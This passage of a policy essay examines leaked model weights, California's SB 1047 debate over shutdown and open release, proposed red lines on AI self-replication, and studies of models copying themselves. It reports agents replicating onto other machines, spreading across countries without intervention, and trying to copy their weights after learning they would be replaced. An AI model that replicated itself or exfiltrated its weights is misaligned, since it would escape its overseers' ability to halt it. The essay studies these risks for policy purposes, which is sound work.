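The takedown requests could remove particular uploads but could not stop any running copy. At 16 bits per weight, the smallest of the four models needs about 17 gigabytes of memory, including the usual 20% overhead, so it fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. Meta had a list of the researchers it had approved but not of the people who used the torrents.

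### The Mistral leak, January 2024

By the time of the second leak, Meta had published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Mistral, a French developer, retrained Llama 2 to make a model for a few early customers. In late January 2024 a compressed version of Mistral's model appeared online under the name Miqu-1-70B. An anonymous user linked to the files on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder.

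Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it was known for releasing models with little publicity. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was the company's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He does not seem to have publicly demanded that anyone remove the files. By the day after his statement, people had run the model and published test results. It matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most tests, and beat the best version of Mistral Medium in some. People outside the company could now run, for free, a model close to its best.

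Mensch said the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify which customer's copy has leaked but does nothing to stop that copy. Mistral had a relationship with the customer and could presumably have penalised it, but had no such power over people who downloaded the files from a link on 4chan.

Meta trained this model's original weights, Mistral retrained them, a customer's employee leaked the result, and strangers ran it. If one of those copies had caused serious harm, investigators would have had three companies to question, none of which could have stopped it. The shutdown test would let a developer supply weights to customers if each customer could stop its own copies. The leak shows a risk in this, because the developer has to rely on every customer's employees not to leak the weights.

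### The claim that SB 1047 would end open release

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that no developer can promise to shut down a model that strangers have downloaded, so a shutdown duty would effectively ban open release. These opponents were responding to different versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22 alone.

The AI Alliance objected to a version of the bill from before June 5. It described a duty to "halt operation of the model and all derivative models", which is accurate if the April text is read literally. It asked how anyone could build a switch to do this for an open model, and suspected that the bill was meant to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. It proposed limiting developers' obligations to cases where they have control.

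The June 5 text excluded some licensed copies from the duty. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. Its complaint, as reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, misquotes the bill, which referred to a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", as saying "not created by the licensor".

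The committee then replaced the definition with one that excluded derivatives beyond the developer's control. It explained that a developer could put the means of shutdown in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model. It told open-source developers in its analysis that they could "rest easy" because the models they download would not contain an immutable kill switch.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against the bill through the summer. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2024), a16z said the bill would "stifle open-source AI". In a letter dated July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) answered the claim that the kill switch could amount to "a de facto ban on open-source AI development". He wrote that the requirement "does not include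 open source models over which the developer has no control", that this had always been his intent, and that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear".

a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply dated August 2, pointed out that the bill's text at the time applied the condition of control only to derivatives, not to covered models themselves. The August 22 text corrected this drafting error.

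The same letter warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they can a backdoor in encryption. That would be a serious danger if developers had to build the switch into the weights. But the final bill only required developers to be able to stop the copies on their own servers, which they can do by ending the programs that run them.

### What the amendments left in place

By September the objection about shutdown had no basis in the bill's text. That month, an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill still said it "would stifle open-source AI development". The charge had some substance, because SB 1047 regulated the release of a model as well as its shutdown.

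Section 22603 of the California Legislature's enrolled text prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Its tests had to account for what people might do to the model after release. These duties were not limited to copies the developer controlled.

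They would have been much easier to meet with a hosted model. Its developer can screen requests, suspend users and repair a safeguard that fails, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. A developer might therefore have been allowed to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights. The critics were right that the bill could block some open releases, but it would have done so through the clause on unreasonable risk.

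Several of them did object to liability for what other people do with a model. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to Wiener warning that larger companies would share fewer models if the law held them liable for someone else's misuse. Opponents feared that Meta in particular would close its models, leaving nothing for startups that could not afford to train their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) advised that developers licensing their models would need to ensure that licensees could not retrain them to have hazardous capabilities. Developers cannot ensure this once the weights are public.

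A letter dated August 8 and hosted by Mozilla (2024) compares open models to a word processor, whose developer cannot reasonably guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The letter also argues that making developers control their users would harm those users' privacy. The privacy argument is strong, since a developer could hardly supervise private use without watching it. The comparison is weaker, because the bill dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, and a word processor adds very little to anyone's ability to cause either.

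The letter objected partly to the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and two weeks later legislators changed the standard to reasonable care. The bill also excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. In applying that exclusion, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's help, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. But the original developer would still have had to anticipate dangerous changes made through fine-tuning too small to create a new covered model.

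The committee had a good reason for making developers responsible for derivatives. Under the June 5 text, a developer could have trained a model, copied it unchanged to other machines and claimed the copies were derivatives, exempt from most of the bill. The committee closed that loophole but made no exception for published weights, so open-weight developers took on the same responsibility.

Wiener argued that the bill added little, because anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users usually prevent claims for purely economic loss. This is a poor answer for the harms in the bill, because people killed in an attack usually have no contract with the developer, and their deaths are not purely economic losses.

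The developer had to submit a compliance statement every year while the covered model remained in "commercial or public use", a requirement that received little attention. A company can turn off a hosted model, but it cannot end public use of an open-weight one, so it might have had to file statements for as long as anybody ran the model. It could have argued that the downloads were derivatives outside its control and did not count, but the text does not settle the point.

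The amendments therefore resolved the objection to shutdown but only softened the objection to liability. That seems right, because a developer cannot stop a copy on a stranger's computer, but it decides whether to publish the weights and can reasonably be held responsible for how carefully it makes that decision.

### Why the shutdown test cannot settle open release

Suppose the invented developer, which can halt 9,500 copies on its own and its partners' servers, publishes its weights, and other people start 20,000 more. This example leaves out the isolated and leaked copies. If every copy counts, the developer can halt 9,500 of 29,500, or 32%, and fails the test. Counting only authorised copies gives the same result, because the licence authorises the downloads. The developer would have failed as soon as one outsider started a copy, so open release counts as prohibited replication under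 either version of the test.

If the test counts only the copies the developer controls, the developer passes because it can halt all 9,500. It would still pass if 20 million people were running copies outside its control. It could even pass by closing its own service, ending its partners' contracts and telling its customers to download the weights, because it would then have no copies to halt.

A test meant to keep AI stoppable should not reward a developer for giving up the ability to stop it. But automatically banning open-weight releases would treat a small translation model like one that can run a cyberattack. The test measures whether someone can shut down every copy. Nobody can do that once the weights are published, but for most published models this does not matter much.

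### What open models offer in return

A ban would also give up benefits. Anyone with the weights can examine a model without its developer's permission, whereas the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents depended on the company for access. AI Alliance argues that open weights help outsiders find weaknesses, which can improve the security of closed models too, and a16z makes a similar case for scrutiny by governments and regulators. But finding a flaw does not fix it in every copy, because people who prefer the flawed version can keep it even after the developer publishes a corrected one.

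Open weights also protect users from a shutdown by the developer. An order like the one that ended access to Fable 5 would not have affected a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines. The Pentagon insisted on similar independence for its copies of Claude, and a small company or a foreign government has at least as much reason to want a model that its developer can't halt.

Smaller companies also benefit because they can build on models they could never afford to train. People who run a model at home do not have to send private questions to a company that may keep them.

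The case for releasing a model's weights is strong if the model could do only limited damage. It is much weaker if the model could help kill thousands of people, because the harm done by a single user with a modified copy might outweigh the benefit to everyone else.

### Regulating the release instead

The alternative is to judge the decision to publish while the developer still holds all the copies. Whoever makes that judgement must assume the model will run permanently on machines nobody can list. SB 1047 left the first judgement to the developer and allowed the Attorney General to challenge it in court. This avoids the need for a licensing office, but the standard is vague. a16z complained that the July text's only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean certainty. "Reasonable care", which replaced it in August, is at least a more familiar standard.

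A capability limit would be more definite. The law could prohibit publishing a model that, in specified tests, gives substantial help with making a biological weapon or carries out a serious cyberattack by itself. The tests would have to include modified versions of the model, since attackers will modify it. The AI Alliance objected to a similar requirement in an early version of the bill because fine-tuning could add almost any capability. A sensible answer is to compare the new model with those already public. If the same fine-tuning makes an existing open model equally dangerous, the new release adds little risk.

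That comparison has a weakness, because each release would make the next one easier to justify. SB 1047 partly guarded against this. It excused harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, unless that source was a covered model or a derivative of one. A developer could not have defended a dangerous answer by showing that another company's large open model gave it too.

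Regulators could also require developers to offer a model first through their own service, where they can still halt every copy, and to publish the weights only after several months without a serious problem. Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards two days after its launch, and Anthropic could still withdraw the model, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published. A delay would miss dangers that take years to appear and would hold up useful models along with harmful ones, but it would restrict releases much less than a ban.

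All these rules work only if they legally apply to the developer. Wiener said SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. a16z replied that the text didn't limit the bill to such companies, and that it could not lawfully regulate developers elsewhere. Even on Wiener's reading, a foreign developer that did no business in the state could publish its weights, and Californians could download them. A capability that American companies are not allowed to publish could therefore still become available through a foreign developer's release.

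Duties on hosts and large operators would help with such models, because those duties apply regardless of who trained the model. A hosting site could be required to remove leaked or prohibited weights within hours. Meta's experience suggests that this would hinder casual users but not people willing to use a torrent. Requiring sites to record everyone who downloads a legal model seems a poor trade-off, because it would create a register of users and still miss people who use torrents.

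Duties on operators are more promising. A company that serves an open-weight model to thousands of customers has the machines, so it can list and halt its own copies, as the Pentagon can with Claude. The law could require anyone running large models above a certain scale to do this, whether the weights were bought, downloaded or stolen. If 15,000 of the 20,000 outside copies ran on such platforms, the developer, its partners and these operators could halt 24,500 of all 29,500 copies, or 83%. The other 5,000 would keep running despite any shutdown order, and a developer that cannot accept this for a particular model should not publish its weights.

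## Bans on self-replication: permission to copy compared with the ability to stop

A developer that publishes a model's weights permits copies that nobody can stop. Proposals to ban AI self-replication mostly aim to prevent a system from copying itself without permission, which is a separate condition from being able to stop the copies. Three well-known proposals differ in which condition they impose and who has to meet it.

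### What the three proposals require

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines, limits that no AI system should cross. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

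This is a strict permission rule. It covers what a system is able to do, so a model that could copy itself without approval violates it even if it never tries. Approval alone is not enough, because a human must also help. If an agent could copy itself to another machine on its owner's instruction without further human help, it would have the ability that the statement prohibits.

However, the statement does not specify whose approval counts. If a thief told a stolen model to spread, the model would have explicit human approval. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. The word "unauthorized" implies that the person giving permission must have a right to give it, but it is still unclear who has that right.

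The statement mentions the ability to stop a model only in its plan for enforcement. Under that plan, governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, partly to gain "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Governments could then stop some models, but the statement does not make this ability a condition of copying them. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Chinese officials who met the scientists were enthusiastic about the statement, but it is not binding.

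The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 signatories include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and the two peers who proposed the British shutdown amendment in the House of Lords. The campaign's website gives examples of red lines without endorsing them, and the call itself lists none. One example would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate themselves "without explicit human authorization". Another, the termination principle, would prohibit developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost".

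A treaty that adopted both examples would require both permission to copy and the ability to stop. But the termination principle does not specify who must be able to terminate the system, or whether "system" includes every copy. If it includes every copy, an open-weight model breaks the rule as soon as a stranger starts one. If it means only the developer's own service, nearly every hosted model complies. Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the weights of the GLM models, has signed the call. Its signature is consistent with publishing weights because signing does not commit anyone to the examples.

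The termination principle comes from the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a declaration by The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society groups. It requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate that system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The explanatory memorandum defines institutions as the public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI. The guidelines do not mention copying, so an institution could make any number of copies, provided it terminated the system once human control was no longer possible.

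Taken literally, this duty begins too late, because an institution that has lost all control of a system cannot terminate it. An earlier draft, hosted by the privacy group EPIC, required termination if the institution "will lose control of the system", so the institution would have had to act while it still could. The final wording makes more sense if "control" refers to what a system does. OpenAI had lost that kind of control over its test agents in July but could still stop them. The Global Call's example avoids the problem by requiring developers to be able to terminate a system before they may develop it, as SB 1047 did for training.

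### Four kinds of copy

Copies fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are authorised and whether they are haltable. In this table, a copy is authorised if the developer or its licence allows it, and haltable if the developer can stop it.

| | Haltable | Not haltable |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | An ordinary hosted service | An open-weight release, or a copy on a customer's isolated network |
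| **Unauthorised** | Extra copies that an agent starts on its developer's servers | An escaped copy |

Even the hosted service counts as authorised only if a developer can give permission in advance. Someone sets a range, such as one to eight copies, and the autoscaler adds copies within it as demand rises, without an engineer approving each one. A rule that required separate approval for every copy would make ordinary operations impossible, but one that accepted a range of one to a million would hardly restrict anything.

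*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) studied models that had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops programs automatically. More than half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure, according to a summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). An agent that starts a second copy because the first is overloaded does what an autoscaler does, but without permission. This is less sinister than an escape, but a developer would still want to know about it.

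A copy's classification can also change. The isolated customer copy counts as one that can be stopped if the rule accepts a shutdown by the customer's staff. An agent that spreads only its instructions and tools, and still relies on a hosted model, looks like an escaped copy to the owners of the machines it enters, but the company hosting the model can still stop it by cutting off its access.

The next table shows what each rule would prohibit if the developer itself must be able to halt every copy. The last column is for a law that requires copying to satisfy both rules.

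| Copy | Shutdown test alone | Permission rule alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open-weight release or isolated customer copy | Prohibited | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Agent's extra copies on the developer's servers | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Escaped copy | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Whether a permission rule or the shutdown test makes a difference depends on where the copy runs. The developer can stop almost anything on its own servers, so only a permission rule restrains an agent there. When copies run elsewhere, the shutdown test is the only restraint on the developer, who can authorise unlimited copying with a one-sentence licence.

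A law could also prohibit only copying that fails both rules, which would cover only escaped copies. This would be the easiest ban to agree on, since hardly anyone defends such copies. But it would accomplish little on its own, because a law cannot stop a copy that has already escaped, and the copy's operator may be unknown. The law would have to require developers to secure the weights and keep agents from accessing them before any copy escapes.

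### Shutdown as the dividing line

One advantage of the shutdown test is that developers can practise for it. An auditor could order the developer to halt a model in one region and then check which chips still have it loaded. An ordinary drill covers only the copies on the developer's list, and OpenAI's list was incomplete in July. To test the list itself, the auditor could secretly start an unlisted copy and time how long the developer took to find it. Approval records are easier to inspect, but they cover only the copies that someone sought approval for.

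The test also avoids questions about what a system intended. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told agents to set up a working copy of a model on another machine. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying the ones already available, although nobody had suggested it. The researchers had approved the copy but not this way of making it. A permission rule would have to specify whether approving a goal means approving every way of reaching it. The shutdown test depends only on whether somebody could stop the resulting copy, and the researchers could because they controlled the test machines.

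Permission can become a formality too. An engineer who gets 200 requests a day for more copies will probably stop reading them carefully. Each copy will then have a human approval on record, though nobody properly thought about whether it should exist.

However, the shutdown test permits unwanted copying. Suppose an agent starts 500 unapproved copies of a trillion-parameter model on its developer's servers. At 16 chips per copy and $2 per chip per hour, the copies cost $16,000 an hour to run, and they could attack other companies in that time. The test still permits this copying as long as the developer can shut down every copy.

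The reply is that the developer must be able to list the copies as well as halt them. If the agent's copies are missing from the list, the developer fails the test until it finds them. If they are on the list, the developer can see them, and a regulator can hold it responsible for choosing to let them run. This answers much of the objection, but software can list 500 copies without anyone looking at the list. The list therefore needs a modest permission rule as well. Each copy must have a named owner and a limit, and software stops any copy that has neither.

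A shutdown test still leaves a developer free to approve reckless growth. The developer could go from 10,000 copies to a million and keep passing, as long as it could still shut down every copy. If a million copies would be dangerous even with reliable shutdown, the law needs to limit the number of copies or what they may do.

The other objection is that the test prohibits deliberate, harmless copying. A company might build a small speech-recognition model into 200,000 hearing aids that never connect to the internet. The company would fail the test because it could not shut down any of the copies, even though the worst they could do is recognize speech incorrectly. A permission rule would allow the copies because the company chose to make them.

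The shutdown test should apply only to models that could cause serious harm, which would exempt hearing aids and most open-weight releases. This makes the test less simple, because regulators would have to judge how dangerous a model is, but they can measure its behavior without knowing its goals. They would still make mistakes. Releasing a dangerous model as harmless is worse than delaying a harmless one, because nobody can later recall all the copies, so the test should apply in doubtful cases until further evaluation settles them.

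This answer seems to justify the test as a rule for powerful models, but not as a general definition of forbidden replication, because a definition that covered hearing aids would lose public support before it stopped an escaped copy.

### How close current systems are to making escaped copies

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's RepliBench is a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to replicate itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

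These percentages do not measure the chance of a successful escape, because the tests are simplified versions of real tasks, which a model would have to complete in sequence without being noticed. A model with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. The models were also better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps of setting up a copy on new hardware and keeping it there. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It explains that the tests are better at ruling replication out than at proving it possible, because a model that passes every test may still fail to put the steps together.

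In May 2026, Air and colleagues published a test of the whole sequence, in which agents had to break into another machine and leave a working copy of a model there. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, released seven months later. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in 15% of all 82.

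The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they were copying an open-weight model from the Qwen family. The open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and each new copy made the next.

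All of this happened on machines the researchers had deliberately made easy to break into. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a network for every new copy would attract attention. These transfers become harder to notice as capable models get smaller. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits.

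On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported experiments with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete individual steps of replication but struggled with the whole sequence. The much larger GLM-5.2 completed the sequence in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that no other open-weight model tested completed it, and that 15 cheap television boxes could together run a relatively large model, though slowly.

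Anthropic estimates that a model small enough for such devices might be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, but does not expect widespread replication immediately. Anthropic sells closed models and was warning about competitors' open-weight ones, so outside researchers should repeat the tests. However, its point that such copies would have no central off switch follows from where they would run.

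Nobody appears to have found a model that has escaped and is spreading by itself. These experiments also don't show that a model would try to, because the Palisade agents were following instructions. The AI Security Institute reported no evidence of spontaneous attempts, which seems to conflict with *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. That study put models under pressure and gave them the means to replicate, so the two may differ in what they count as spontaneous. Air and colleagues also mention a 2024 study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced.

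These results make the Beijing statement's wording hard to apply. Qwen3.6-27B can already copy itself without human assistance, at least onto badly protected machines, so it violates the statement read literally. A regulator could avoid that conclusion by counting only abilities that work against realistic defences. Opus 4.6 has much of the skill but no access to its own weights. Anthropic can keep it from copying itself by guarding those weights, but this is no longer possible for a model anyone can download.

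The Global Call's website cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that companies have begun putting red lines into practice, but both companies have loosened their rules on self-replication. Anthropic's framework originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but Air and colleagues report that the 2026 version drops it from the list of capabilities that trigger them. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so a model's ability to copy itself no longer delays its release.
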